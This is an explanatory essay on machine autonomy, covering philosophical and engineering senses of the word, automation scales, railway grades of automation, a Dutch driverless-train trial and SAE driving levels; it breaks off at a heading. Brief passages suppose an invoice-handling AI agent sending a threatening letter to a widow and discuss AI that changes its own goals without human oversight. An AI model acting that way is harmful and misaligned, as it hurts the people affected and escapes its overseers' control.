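# Levels of autonomy in deployed AI systems and what artificial moral agents would require

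## Driverless trains, moral machines and what autonomy means

Engineers call a machine autonomous when it can carry out a task without a person directing each step. Driverless metro trains and self-driving cars fit that description, as do AI agents, which use a language model to plan and take actions through software. Philosophers, who have used the word for longer, call a being autonomous only if it acts on reasons that it can examine, accept or reject. A machine can be highly autonomous in the engineers' sense without being autonomous at all in the philosophers' sense, and much of the argument about machines and moral decisions goes wrong because people confuse the two.

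### The question in 2006

In *Why Machine Ethics?*, a short article for engineers, the philosopher Colin Allen, the bioethics lecturer Wendell Wallach and the consultant Iva Smit (2006) linked driverless trains to machine ethics, the attempt to build moral decision-making into computers and robots. They began with a runaway trolley that will kill five workers on its present track, or one if the driver steers it down a branch, and asked what the reader would do and what a computer would do. They wondered whether driverless trains, which already ran at airports and were spreading to city metros, might be an early test for machine ethics, though they described the trains of the day as "ethically oblivious".

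The trolley case comes from *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967). Foot thought it plain that the driver should steer towards the one man rather than the five. She wanted to explain why, when the numbers are the same, a judge may not frame and execute one innocent man to stop rioters from killing five hostages. Her answer was that the driver has a duty not to injure the five and the same duty not to injure the one. He cannot keep both, so he should do the least injury. The judge would injure one person to aid others, and the duty to aid is generally weaker than the duty not to injure.

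Later writers gave the choice to a bystander at a switch, or replaced the switch with a large man on a bridge who could be pushed onto the track. Wallach (2009), in *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, notes that most people would throw the switch and only a few would push the man. This is awkward for a programmer, because software that only counted lives would make the choice Foot accepted for the driver but would also push the man, which would appal most people.

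Allen and colleagues argued that machine morality should concern train builders, even though they already have safety engineering. A toaster that catches fire is intolerable, though nobody blames the toaster. A machine that causes harm without detecting it may be just as blameless, but that is no comfort to the person it hurts. They argued that engineers of complex systems commonly cannot predict what the machine will do in a new situation. Hundreds of people at different companies build the parts, and perhaps nobody understands how the whole system will respond. To keep harm low, such a system must itself identify possible harms and choose its actions accordingly.

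Product specifications also don't settle what counts as working properly for a robot that faces moral choices. A good chess computer wins at chess, and a good robotic vacuum cleaner cleans the floor. But should a good household robot abandon its owner's errand to help a stranger? Should it hand the decision to a person whenever every option might hurt someone, and if it does, is it autonomous enough to be worth having?

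Wallach and Allen's own example of a machine decision was much smaller. Allen had driven from Texas to California without using a particular credit card, and when he tried to buy fuel with it, the card company's computer treated the purchase as suspicious and flagged his account. A person on the telephone listened to his story and removed the flag. Little was at stake, but Wallach and Allen then asked how people would feel if an automated medical system refused a relative a life-saving operation.

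The argument is a little hasty, because engineers who cannot foresee every situation can instead reduce the number of situations by fencing the track, lowering the speed, or making the machine stop and call somebody. Allen and colleagues partly concede this when they say that attention should turn to more human intervention if there are clear limits to what moral machines can do, yet elsewhere in the article they call building such machines "necessary and inevitable". Wallach's later essay makes a better distinction. In simple applications, designers can anticipate every situation and program a response to each. A machine likely to meet circumstances they could not anticipate needs some way to evaluate its options, or else people should stop giving machines those jobs.

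When London Underground first tested driverless trains in April 1964, rail workers feared for their jobs and passengers did not quite believe the safety claims, according to Allen and colleagues. They thought a good record would win over some of the doubters. But they were sure that most passengers would still believe some crises were beyond the scope of any programming and would prefer human judgment in them, and that some of those crises would call for ethical judgment.

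### Agents, moral agents and moral patients

Automation is the use of a technical system to perform a function that a person used to perform. The US Federal Aviation Administration defines it in nearly the same way in *Automation* (2003), a chapter of its design standard. A textbook chapter on human-computer interaction, also titled *Automation*, quotes a wider definition that includes functions a person could conceivably perform, even if nobody ever did.

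In computing, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them towards some goal, so even a thermostat just about qualifies.

A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and that others can fairly hold responsible for what it does. A moral patient is a being to whom others owe moral duties. People must not harm a newborn baby, but nobody blames it for anything, so it is a moral patient and not a moral agent. The workers on the trolley track are both. Wallach is talking about moral patients when he writes of protecting "humans or other entities worthy of moral consideration". Whether a machine could be a moral patient is a separate question from whether it could be a moral agent.

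An artificial moral agent (AMA) is a machine that makes moral decisions and acts on them, though some authors reserve the term for a machine that would be a moral agent in the full sense. Allen and colleagues had the more modest aim of finding "ways of getting artificial agents to act as if they were moral agents". They observed that philosophers and lawyers often take moral agency to require a sentient being with free will, and admitted that they disagreed among themselves about whether a computer could have a mind. They continued because an engineer can try to make a machine behave acceptably without settling that question.

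In *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, an interview a few years later, Allen compared the "artificial" in "artificial moral agent" to that in "artificial sweetener", which is not sugar. He thought that without the word, people risk losing sight of their own part in shaping the machine. Some critics object instead to the word "agent", which they say helps people disown the consequences of their technology. Allen took the worry seriously but hoped that the odd phrase would make users wary. That seems optimistic, since people get used to odd phrases.

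The word "decide" needs similar care. Engineers say a computer decides when it selects one of several options and no person makes that selection. The computer need not understand the options or care about them. Allen said he was less concerned with whether this is "really" decision-making than with whether machines can weigh the factors that matter. That is surely the right priority for the credit card, but whether a machine really decides is harder to set aside when the question is who to blame.

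### Three senses of autonomy

People call a machine autonomous for at least three different reasons.

People sometimes call a machine autonomous when they mean only that somebody has handed a function over to it. Cruise control, for example, holds a car at a set speed, which the driver used to do. The driver still steers, watches the road and can take back control of the speed at any moment, so "automated" describes the system better than "autonomous".

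People sometimes call a machine autonomous when they mean that nobody is supervising it. A robotic vacuum cleaner, for example, cleans an empty flat, turning at walls and returning to its charger. This is operational autonomy, the ability to carry out a task without a person directing each step. The owner still chose the task, and the manufacturer wrote the rules the vacuum follows.

People sometimes use "autonomy" to mean self-government, in which an agent governs itself by reasons. Suppose an accountant comes to believe that her firm's scheme cheats its pensioners, thinks it over, and refuses to sign. She has changed what she is trying to do because she saw a reason to. In *Fully autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2019) traces this sense to Kant's phrase about giving oneself the law, and points out that engineers use the word in a much weaker sense. They assume that the machine has a fixed goal.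 A self-driving car's goal is to get from one place to another safely and efficiently, and calling it "autonomous" means only that it can work out how.

Operational autonomy and self-government can each exist without the other. The vacuum cleaner works unsupervised but has no say over its purpose, while a soldier under constant supervision can still refuse an order to shoot a prisoner. Removing a machine's supervisor, for however long, therefore does not by itself bring it any closer to the accountant's self-government.

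Today's deployed machines are best described as having constrained autonomy, meaning operational autonomy within a task, an environment and a set of rules that people have fixed. Even enthusiasts for military robots have used "autonomy" this way. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, urged the armed forces to use more autonomy. The Federation of American Scientists explained in *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* that the board meant automating a particular function within programmed limits, and was not asking for computers that make independent decisions.

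Philosophers disagree about whether self-government is a higher level on the same scale. The University of Cape Town's *Self-Driving Cars & Care Bots* (2025) argues that machines are not on that scale at all, because programming and outside inputs determine what they do and they make no laws for themselves. It recommends calling them "independently functional" rather than "autonomous". The practical worry behind this is a good one, since a misleading label may encourage people to give up responsibility for what a machine does. The premise about programming is weaker, because genes and upbringing shape people too, and anyone who thinks humans are autonomous despite this needs to explain why programming is different.

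Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, a chapter for the Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI, takes the opposite view, that autonomy is a matter of degree. He borrows three measures from the philosopher Margaret Boden. An agent is more autonomous the more its past experience has shaped its behaviour, the more the mechanisms that direct it arise from within instead of from outside design, and the more it can reflect on those mechanisms and change them. Machines can have some autonomy by all three measures. Wheeler adds that even a machine that scored highly would not be fully autonomous, because full autonomy also requires an agent to arrive at its own plan of life and revise it in the light of evidence. There is no agreed answer, even for people, to what makes a plan the agent's own. Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, notes the many competing accounts of how an autonomous agent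 relates to its own desires and values.

Most writers on the long-term risks of AI have thought that a machine could not rationally change its final goal, because giving up a goal is a poor way of achieving it. Totschnig thinks this view rests on questionable assumptions about what goals are. He argues that a machine with a general understanding of the world and of itself might well change its goal, as people do, though he claims only that this is possible in principle. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) defines its third and highest level of autonomy as AI that can develop its own objectives without responsible human oversight, and argues that nobody should build it.

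The dispute changes little for the driverless cars and trains now in use. Even Wheeler, who is as sympathetic to machine autonomy as anyone cited here, says flatly that a self-driving car is not a blameworthy moral agent.

### A ten-step scale, and four scales in its place

Engineers graded how work was divided between people and computers long before self-driving cars existed. The best-known scale comes from underwater work. In the 1970s divers were reaching depths where the work put their lives at risk, and nobody knew how to build a robot that could do one-off jobs on the seabed by itself. It made sense to let a person and a computer share control of a remote arm. In one program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, such an arm took a nut off a bolt by gripping it, turning it half a circle and pulling. If the pull met more than a set resistance, the arm went back and turned the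 nut again. The operator started the program and could take over at any time.

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten ways of sharing a job like this. Researchers usually cite the scale in the form that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, later gave it, which runs roughly as follows:

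1. The person does everything and the computer offers no help.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out the recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then goes ahead.
7. It acts, and then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own program selects that course.
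10. It decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

The scale measures different things at different steps. Steps 2 to 4 concern who thinks of the options, steps 5 and 6 concern whose consent the action needs, and steps from 7 onwards concern only what the person is told about the action. No step covers how the computer got its information.

Parasuraman and colleagues tried to fix this by splitting the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. A designer grades each function separately, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system has a profile instead of a single number. A navigation app gathers and analyses traffic reports without the driver's help and recommends a route, but the driver does all the steering. With cruise control, the driver picks the speed and the car maintains it. Both could loosely be called half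 automatic, but their profiles are very different.

The model was meant to help designers choose which functions to automate and how far. Their main criterion was to be the effect on the people involved, because automation changes a person's work as well as removing some of it. The secondary criteria were how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

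Experimental evidence supports looking at functions separately. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment with a simulated control task. When the computer selected among the options, people had less work and understood the situation better, though results improved only slightly. When person and computer generated the options jointly, they did significantly worse than either did alone. This suggests that performance doesn't change steadily along the scale, since a halfway setting produced worse results than both ends.

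### What a level leaves out

The most serious objection to levels of autonomy is that a single number doesn't show which function people have handed over to a system, or under what conditions. Conditions matter at least as much as functions. A robot arm on an assembly line and a self-driving taxi may both act without human approval, which puts them near the top of the scale. But the arm is reliable, as Totschnig says, because people have carefully prepared its surroundings, while the taxi has to cope with whatever is in the street.

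The Defense Science Board reached a similar view after reviewing many Pentagon-funded studies of levels of autonomy. It judged the levels "counter-productive" because they focused attention on the computer rather than on how the computer and its operator work together, and because they wrongly implied that a vehicle could stay at one level for an entire mission. A drone may take off, fly between waypoints and return to base by itself when the radio link fails, but depend on a person to interpret what its camera shows, so no single level describes the whole flight. The board proposed that designers instead specify which tasks the person and the computer each perform in each phase of a mission, and its briefing slides advised abandoning the effort to define levels.

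Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) extended the argument of the board's report in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. According to the University of Colorado summary of the article, the first myth is that autonomy has a single dimension, when self-sufficiency and self-directedness are different things. A robot may be able to do a job but not have permission to start it, or have permission but be unable to do it.

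Another criticism is that the models predict badly. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how operators work with automation, agree with their colleague David Kaber that models of this type may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that research should move out of constrained, artificial settings. This also counts against the control-task experiment, which was a simulation.

Even so, a scale is still useful for assigning duties. Steps 5 and 6 differ in whether the operator must act to stop a mistake. At step 5 nothing happens until the operator approves, so the operator has to judge the recommendation and the designer has to show enough information to judge it. At step 6 the system goes ahead unless the operator vetoes the action in time, so the operator must be awake and at the screen before the time runs out. An employer needs that distinction to write a job description, and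 an investigator needs it after an accident. The Federal Aviation Administration's standard includes a table of levels, and railways and carmakers have their own scales.

The complaint about prediction still applies here, though. A scale can easily require an operator to watch and intervene, but if people in real control rooms cannot keep that up, it has assigned a duty nobody can perform and largely determined who will be blamed. The board's allocation of duties by phase is more precise but takes a much longer document. A level is a reasonable abbreviation for such a document if the task, function and conditions are stated with it.

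### Four cases to compare

Four cases differ in how much people decide before the machine starts. In the first, a train follows a fixed procedure on a closed track. Its engineers can list nearly everything that will happen to it and choose a safe fallback, which is what the system does when it has a fault or meets a situation it cannot handle.

In the second, a road vehicle perceives its surroundings and plans its own path within an operating domain, which is the set of places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is approved to drive. People choose the destination and the domain, and the vehicle responds to what happens on the road, such as a cyclist wobbling.

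In the third, software receives an open-ended task, such as sorting out a company's unpaid invoices, and works out both the steps and much of what the task means. Whoever gave the instruction may never have considered whether it covers sending a threatening letter to a widow.

In the fourth, a machine would act on its own moral judgment. It would spare the five people, or refuse to push the man off the bridge, because it believed their lives mattered, and it could come to think its instructions were wrong.

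## What a driverless train decides and what it leaves to people

Railways have their own scale for grading train automation. Some of the objections to levels of autonomy don't apply to it, because each grade stands for a published list of functions. The scale is part of an international standard for automated urban railways. The list also appears in *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), in which the Office of Rail and Road, Britain's rail regulator, sets out what operators should consider before they carry passengers on trains with no staff aboard.

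### Five grades of automation

The standard divides the work between people and the train system by Grade of Automation (GoA). At GoA0 the driver runs on sight, much as a tram driver does in a street. At GoA1 a person still drives, but the system protects the route and keeps trains a safe distance apart. GoA2 is semi-automated, with a driver in the cab who watches the track and is responsible for the doors. GoA3 has no driver but keeps an attendant on board, and GoA4 needs no staff on the train.

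| Function | GoA0 | GoA1 | GoA2 | GoA3 | GoA4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route | Staff, with points under system control | System | System | System | System |
| Safe distance between trains | Staff | System | System | System | System |
| Safe speed | Staff | Staff, partly supervised by system | System | System | System |
| Acceleration and braking | Staff | Staff | Staff | System | System |
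| Avoiding obstacles and people on the track | Staff | Staff | Staff | System | System |
| Doors and safe starting | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff or system | System |
| Putting the train into service and checking its condition | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System |
| Detecting and handling emergencies | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System, control-centre staff, or both |

"Staff" here means that staff are responsible for the function, even if they use a machine to carry it out. That explains why the fourth row of the regulator's copy of the table leaves acceleration and braking with staff at GoA2, while Siemens' *Rail automation in mass transit systems* (2013), a manufacturer's background paper, describes a driver who only starts the train and a system that then drives it to the next station and stops at the platform. *Use cases for obstacle detection and track intrusion detection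 systems* (Hyde, Ulianov and colleagues, 2021) also lists stopping as automatic at that grade, so in practice a GoA2 driver mostly watches for hazards.

The system first takes over functions that depend on the railway's own equipment, such as checking which way the points lie and whether another train occupies the next stretch of line. It takes over watching for people later, at GoA3. It never takes over emergencies completely, since even at GoA4 the standard allows control-centre staff to handle fires, derailments and evacuations. "Unattended" therefore means only that no railway staff are on the train.

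A grade also describes how a railway runs its trains, even if its computers could support more automation. London's Docklands Light Railway has run since 1987 at what would now count as GoA3, and the Office of Rail and Road notes that it is technically capable of GoA4.

### Train operation and train protection

Two systems do what a passenger would call driving. The train operation system does the driver's job of accelerating, holding a speed and braking for the station. The train protection system tracks the train's position and speed, and brakes if the train goes too fast or would run past the point it is cleared to reach. According to Siemens, the protection system monitors the operation computer and corrects it if necessary.

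A driverless train gets permission to move from a trackside computer, which follows every train on its section of line, calculates how far each may go, and sends that limit by radio. On older lines, a train may not enter a fixed block of track until the train ahead has left it. Newer lines use a moving block, in which the gap between two trains must be the braking distance at the current speed plus a safety margin. The computer recalculates this gap as the trains move. A separate installation called the interlocking controls the points and prevents conflicting routes.

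Train operation has a little freedom within these limits. In Nuremberg, which has Germany's first driverless metro, it uses spare seconds in the timetable to save electricity by adjusting the speed between stations, according to Schwarz (2005) in *Aus SMARAGT wird RUBIN*, an article in the city's magazine. Protection has no such freedom, and it overrides train operation whenever the two conflict. *The Latest Advancements in Fully Automated Train Operation*, by Gurnik, Matowicki and colleagues, keeps this arrangement for planned trials on a Czech regional line, specifying that automatic driving commands must always stay within the limits of the European train protection system. So most of what a driverless train decides, in the engineers' sense of the word, is how fast to drive within limits that something else has set.

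### A normal departure

Schwarz, writing before the Nuremberg line opened, described how a driverless train stops at a station. The protection computer identifies the station from its own record of the train's position. It stops the train to within centimetres, sets a lock that prevents departure, and releases the doors. Passengers get on and off while sensors monitor the track ahead of and behind the train. Lights and a tone warn that the doors are about to close. Once they close, the computer lifts the lock and the train departs.

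The British principles spell out what must be true before a train may leave. Permission from the signalling is not enough. The operating system must also receive positive confirmation that:

- no emergency alarm is outstanding;
- every train door and platform door is closed, secured and clear of obstruction;
- no obstacle is on the track ahead or in the gap beside the train.

The confirmation has to be positive so that the train stays where it is if a sensor dies and sends nothing. If a train stopped between stations cannot confirm within a set time that it is safe to move, staff treat it as failed and go to recover it.

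If a rucksack strap is caught in a driverless train's doors, the doors reopen and try to close again. After a fixed number of attempts, the controllers get an alarm, and the doors stay open until an authorised person resets them. Nobody can skip this procedure, and the Office of Rail and Road wants it to be impossible for either the system or a person to move the train while the obstruction is there. A driver who was running late and could see that it was only a strap might have left anyway.

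### What happens after an obstacle alarm

Now suppose that the train has begun to pull out and something falls in front of it. Under the British principles, events should run like this:

1. The platform sensors detect the object. They have to keep working while any part of the train is beside the platform.
2. The train makes an emergency brake application automatically, and an alarm goes off in the control room.
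3. The system keeps the next train out of the platform.
4. An authorised and competent person finds out what triggered the sensors and records it.
5. Once somebody has dealt with the cause, an authorised person resets the system and records why. The train confirms that it is safe to move, and only then does the service resume.

Between stations the procedure is much the same. Where safety requires it, and as far as is reasonably practicable, the train must detect obstacles in the space it is about to pass through. The faster it goes, the further ahead it must detect them. Once it stops, it stays there until an authorised person has recorded the suspected cause, how it was resolved, and that it is safe to continue.

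A train may therefore stop without a person's approval but needs approval to start again. On Sheridan and Verplank's ten-step scale, stopping is at about step 7, where the computer acts and then informs a person, while restarting is no higher than step 5, where the computer acts only if a person approves. Designers can accept unnecessary stops because a stationary train is usually safe, although a train on fire in a tunnel is not. Stopping for a plastic sheet makes a few hundred people late, but a train allowed to classify the sheet as harmless and continue might one day misclassify a real hazard.

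Controllers decide more of the response to some alarms. When a train reports a serious fault in its own equipment, they decide whether to stop it at once or take it out of service at the next opportunity. When a passenger pulls an alarm with the train still partly in the platform, the train stops. If the train is further along the line, the controllers direct it to the next suitable stopping point, where help can reach it. In each case the relevant camera picture should appear on their screen immediately.

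### Platform doors and sensors in place of a driver's judgment

A driver coming into a station constantly makes small judgments, such as whether a man near the platform edge is drunk or a child is about to go after her ball. Driverless metros mostly remove the need for these judgments. The simplest way is to build a wall along the platform edge, with doors that open only when a train is standing behind them, so that neither the man nor the child can fall onto the track.

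Nuremberg uses sensors instead. Radar and cameras watch the track at the platforms, and other sensors raise an alarm if somebody walks into the tunnel, according to Fraunhofer's *Safe and driverless public transport*. Siemens describes how such a system responds when a person or a large object falls onto the track. An approaching train brakes at once if it is near. If it is farther away, it may continue to the beginning of the platform and stop there. Trains in the neighbouring stations must wait. Controllers see live video of the track, along with a recording that starts ten seconds before the alarm, so they can tell whether a suitcase or a passenger fell.

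The sensors apply a deliberately crude rule about size and place, so they do not have to make that distinction. The rule would be a poor substitute for a driver's judgment on a busy street, but it works in a metro because the builders have already removed most of what a driver would have to judge. Metro trains usually run in tunnels or on viaducts, where the public can hardly reach the track, and so, as Hyde and colleagues point out, they need intrusion sensors only at the platforms.

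Some of what a driver does is harder to replace because nobody wrote it down. Drivers notice a dip in the rail, floodwater or a fight in the front carriage. The Office of Rail and Road asks operators to find other ways of catching such things, and gives some examples. Under one of its measures, if unattended running has stopped for more than 24 hours, the operator must send a train along the whole line to check for obstructions. That train must not carry passengers in unattended service.

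Nuremberg also kept staff. The transport company retrained about 85 people, including drivers and workshop workers, to help passengers in stations and on trains and to drive a stranded train off the line manually. Schwarz reports that the company considered this last task the least likely to be needed. Controllers watch the service and can intervene.

### How widely driverless trains run, and how safely

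At the end of 2023 GoA4 metros covered 2,279 km in 60 urban areas, according to *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), a survey by UITP, the international public transport association. That was 11% of the world's metro length and 75% more than in 2020. Two thirds of the GoA4 length was in Asia and the Pacific. In 2000 only 13 urban areas had such a line.

China has since come close to that world total by itself. The Xinhua report *越来越多中国城市应用全自动无人驾驶地铁* (毛 and 包, 2026) put the country's fully automatic lines at 2,074 km in 25 cities on 30 June 2026, of which 1,925 km ran at GoA4. The figures come from China's urban rail association (中国城市轨道交通协会), which also counts some suburban and light systems, so it would be wrong to add them to UITP's. Driverless operation is becoming the usual choice for new Chinese metro lines. Automatic lines made up 54% of the length that opened in 2025, according to the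 association's *2025 年中国内地城轨交通线路概况* (2026).

Growth elsewhere is patchier. Riyadh's six driverless lines total 176 km, according to Gulf News' *List*, and Xinhua's *New Sydney rail line opens to commuters* (2026) reports that Sydney's driverless trains have run on a continuous 66 km route since October 2026. The United States lags far behind, according to Fortune's *'The transit world is where innovation goes to die'* (2026), though Washington has advanced a plan to let computers fully control one of its subways and Los Angeles wants to build a new automated line. Railway PRO's *Study* cites an estimate by the operator RATP Dev that the world has just over 2,300 km of GoA4 line and could have twice as much by 2030. Given the Chinese figures, the 2,300 km estimate is probably already out of date.

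The safety record is harder to establish than the mileage. Nuremberg's operator told Fraunhofer that passengers travel reliably, punctually and safely, and that overall the computer does better than drivers did. KOINNO's *Prüfung und Beschaffung einer vollautomatischen U-Bahn*, a German case study in public procurement, reports that the two automatic lines carry about 210,000 passengers on an average working day, with an availability of over 99%. But availability measures whether the trains run, and a system with high availability could still injure people. Intelligent Transport's *Automated Metros* argues that the long list of driverless metros in service shows that railways understand and control the risks. This is decent evidence that nothing is badly wrong, but it doesn't provide an accident rate.

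A proper comparison would need injuries per passenger journey on driven and driverless lines that are otherwise alike, and they rarely are. Driverless lines tend to be newer and to have better signalling, and many have platform doors, which would prevent falls just as well with a driver in the cab. According to the trade article, staff on board do nothing for the safety of the system itself but could significantly improve the safety of passengers, for instance during an emergency evacuation.

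### The Dutch trial on an open railway

Ordinary railways are much harder to run without drivers than metros are. Their trains are often heavier and faster, and Hyde and colleagues explain that trains need far longer to stop than road vehicles do. Their project aimed to detect obstacles up to 2,000 m ahead. The track is also open to the weather and to trespassers, crosses roads, and carries many kinds of train. European railways have had a common specification for GoA2 on main lines since 2023, but Gurnik and colleagues describe the one for GoA3 and GoA4 as still in development.

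A trial in the Netherlands gives some idea of how far driverless trains still have to go. *Results of automatically stabling a train* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) describes a passenger train that the national operator, NS, converted to drive itself between Hengelo and Enschede stations, about 8 km apart. The aim was to automate the movement of empty trains between platforms and yards. Between June and September 2025, the train made 49 autonomous runs, covering about 392 km in 9 hours and 45 minutes, on a line shared with regional, intercity and freight traffic. A safety driver was always on board. In some tests, a remote driver in Utrecht, 116 km away, stopped the train and then drove it.

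The first week went badly because several new systems had to work together and the track data was sometimes wrong. After that, the train stopped where it was supposed to, coupled and uncoupled, and shut itself down. When the perception system failed or the train lost its position, it braked and remained stopped.

A neural network searched camera images for people, trains, buffer stops and road vehicles, and estimated how far away each one was. A second program then checked where each object was in relation to the track. The train had to stop for anything on the track or within half a metre of it, and slow down for anything between half a metre and a metre and a half from it.

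In tests with the train standing still, the stereo camera consistently detected a mannequin in an adult-size reflective vest in daylight at up to 50 m. A second set of sensors, which included LiDAR (a device that measures distance with laser light), detected it at up to 70 m. For trains and buffer stops, the ranges were 70 m and 90 m. Only the stereo camera was used to control the train when it was moving, so the relevant range for people is 50 m.

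The moving tests with the mannequin took place in a yard at 20 km/h. Braakman and colleagues report that after they fixed some early faults, the train missed no real obstacle. It did raise false alarms about passengers standing safely behind the platform line and about trains on the next track in a curve, and it often slowed down unnecessarily in stations.

The clean record is encouraging but rests on little evidence. The team made at least ten runs at the mannequin. A detector that missed one person in four, which no railway would accept, would still get through ten independent runs without a miss about 6% of the time. On a separate set of test images, the network missed some obstacles, mainly distant ones and ones in crowds. The trial also didn't cover night, snow or equipment broken on purpose. Braakman and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say that the train is not a complete system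 ready for service.

### How far a train needs to see

Fifty metres sounds like a reasonable distance until one works out how long a train takes to stop. A train that brakes steadily at a rate *a* from a speed *v* travels a distance

d = v² / 2a

before it stops. Suppose that it brakes at 1 m/s², losing 1 metre per second of speed every second, and that it starts braking the instant it sees something. If it can see 60 m, then v² = 2 × 1 × 60 = 120, so v is about 11 m/s, or 39 km/h. The Hengelo line has a speed limit of 125 km/h, which is 34.7 m/s. From that speed the train needs 34.7² / 2, or about 600 m. Because the speed is squared, a train going three times as fast needs nine times the distance.

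Braakman and colleagues calculated their train's stopping distance from its maximum deceleration of 1.1 m/s² and a one-second delay before the brakes act. The train needs 20 m to stop from 20 km/h and 50 m from 34 km/h. Since the camera's range is 50 m, they conclude that the system could cover speeds up to 34 km/h in good visibility. Stopping from 80 km/h takes 247 m, and the same calculation gives about 580 m for 125 km/h.

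The figure of 34 km/h is slightly too high. A train braking from that speed would stop right at the person, but the trial called for a gap of 15 m. To stop within 35 m, the train could go no faster than about 28 km/h.

The report gives the trial's top speed as 125 km/h in one place and 80 km/h in another, but both are far too fast for the train to stop within the camera's range. If a person came into view 50 m ahead of a train doing 80 km/h, the train would cover 22 m before the brakes took hold and would still be doing about 75 km/h when it reached the person. At those speeds, safety depended on the signals, the barriers at the level crossings and the safety driver. A human driver cannot stop from 125 km/h within 50 m either, but can usually see much further than that on a straight line in daylight, and can sound the horn.

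Braakman and colleagues suggest two remedies. The railway could limit the train to 30 km/h outside the stations and yards, which would make it safer but slower. It could also put sensors beside the track at curves and level crossings to alert the train to obstacles that its own sensors could not yet detect. The second remedy is the metro's solution again, since it moves the problem of dealing with obstacles from the train to the track.

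### Five workers and a child

The trolley case looks rather different on a railway like this. We can imagine the trolley in Allen and colleagues' version as a GoA4 train, with the five workers still ahead of it and a child on the branch instead of the lone worker.

The dilemma would arise only if the train could detect both groups before it reached the points, count the people in each, and recognise that one of them was a child. The Dutch train could do none of this reliably. Its network had a single class for people. The developers left out finer classes, such as children or workers in safety vests, because the train was not going to react differently to them. Another program estimated the path of the rails, but only as far as the first set of points. The train's braking depended on the closest object in the danger zone, so five workers would have produced the same command as one.

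With better sensors, a future train may well be able to count the workers and spot the child. It still could not choose between them, because a train does not steer. The interlocking sets the points for a route and locks them before the train gets permission to enter. It keeps them locked as the train approaches, since points that move under a train can derail it. If a signaller cancels the route at the last moment, the points generally will not move until the train has had time to stop. A human driver on a modern metro therefore also lacks the choice that the driver in Foot's story had. The standard's table puts points under system control even at GoA0, where "the system" means the railway as a whole, not just the train.

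The train can only brake. Braking is the best it can do for the five and doesn't harm the child, so the train doesn't have to choose between them. If the brakes have failed, as they presumably have on a runaway trolley, the train can do nothing, so it has no decision to make.

Engineers could design a train to request the other branch in an emergency, but they would have to weaken the locking, which prevents derailments and collisions that might kill hundreds of people. Weakening it for a situation that hardly ever arises would be a very bad trade-off.

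The rules are also meant to prevent this situation. Under the British principles, workers may not routinely work near unattended trains. If they have to be there, trains normally stop running unattended, and any train that must move, for example to test equipment, does so under special restrictions. A train also may not continue running unattended when controllers know, or have good reason to suspect, that somebody is on the track. So if five workers are standing in front of a moving GoA4 train, something has already gone wrong, and an investigator would want to know who let the workers in and why the trains were still running.

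People still make moral choices about the railway, but they make them earlier, usually in an office. The Dutch train's developers gave it a single class for people, so it treats a child and an adult alike. They also ranked missing an obstacle that could damage the train as its worst possible mistake. Missing a person came next, because it leaves the train intact, and a false alarm was the least serious. That order is defensible, since a damaged train may have many people in it, but it is a judgment about whose safety comes first.

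Regulators have made similar choices. The Office of Rail and Road expects automatic systems to be at least as safe as the people they replace, though it could have set a higher standard. It requires obstacle detection between stations only where it is needed for safety and so far as is "reasonably practicable", which in British law allows cost to be weighed against risk. It also wants braking rates that do not endanger people, which limits how hard a train may brake for someone on the track when passengers are standing.

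The speed limit may be the most important of these choices. By the Dutch team's figures, a train travelling at 30 km/h stops in 40 m, which is within its camera's range. If a child walks onto the line 50 m ahead, a train at 30 km/h stops before reaching her, but a train at 80 km/h hits her at nearly full speed.

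## What a driverless car decides on public roads

A driverless car shares the road with cyclists, delivery vans and children, and nobody can keep unexpected hazards off a street as metro builders keep them off a track. The car also has to steer, which a train does not, so its designers have to leave far more of the driving to the software.

### Six levels of driving automation

Carmakers describe driving automation using a scale from J3016, a standard published by the engineering society SAE International. A car's level depends on who controls it, who watches the road, and who takes over when something goes wrong.

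| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Does not apply |
| 1 | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3 | System | System | Driver, when the system asks | Limited conditions |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
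| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a person could drive |

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps its distance from the car in front, is level 1. Level 2 systems such as Ford's BlueCruise also steer, but the driver must keep watching. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, the American insurers' road safety institute, warns that the monotony of supervising wears down drivers' attention and that many trust the technology too much. At level 3 the driver may stop watching but has to take over on request. Level 3 cars are very rare, and level 5 cars do not exist.

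A level 4 car does all the driving, but only inside its operating domain. There may be nobody on board who can drive, so the car has to handle every fault and surprise itself, if only by stopping somewhere safe. Designers can promise that only for the kinds of road and weather they have prepared for. If the domain excludes fog and fog comes down, the car must end the trip safely. The level does not measure driving skill, since a shuttle that circles a campus at walking pace and a taxi that crosses San Francisco at night can both be level 4.

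People set the boundaries of a driverless car's domain. In California, a company names the domain in its permit application, and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars pose an unreasonable risk there. The company may not expand its territory without approval, according to a letter from the state's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC, 2026). In November 2025, the DMV let Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, operate across the whole Bay Area and nearly all of Southern California (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*). A year later, the DMV withdrew its permission for Waymo to use the freeways.

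### One decision cycle

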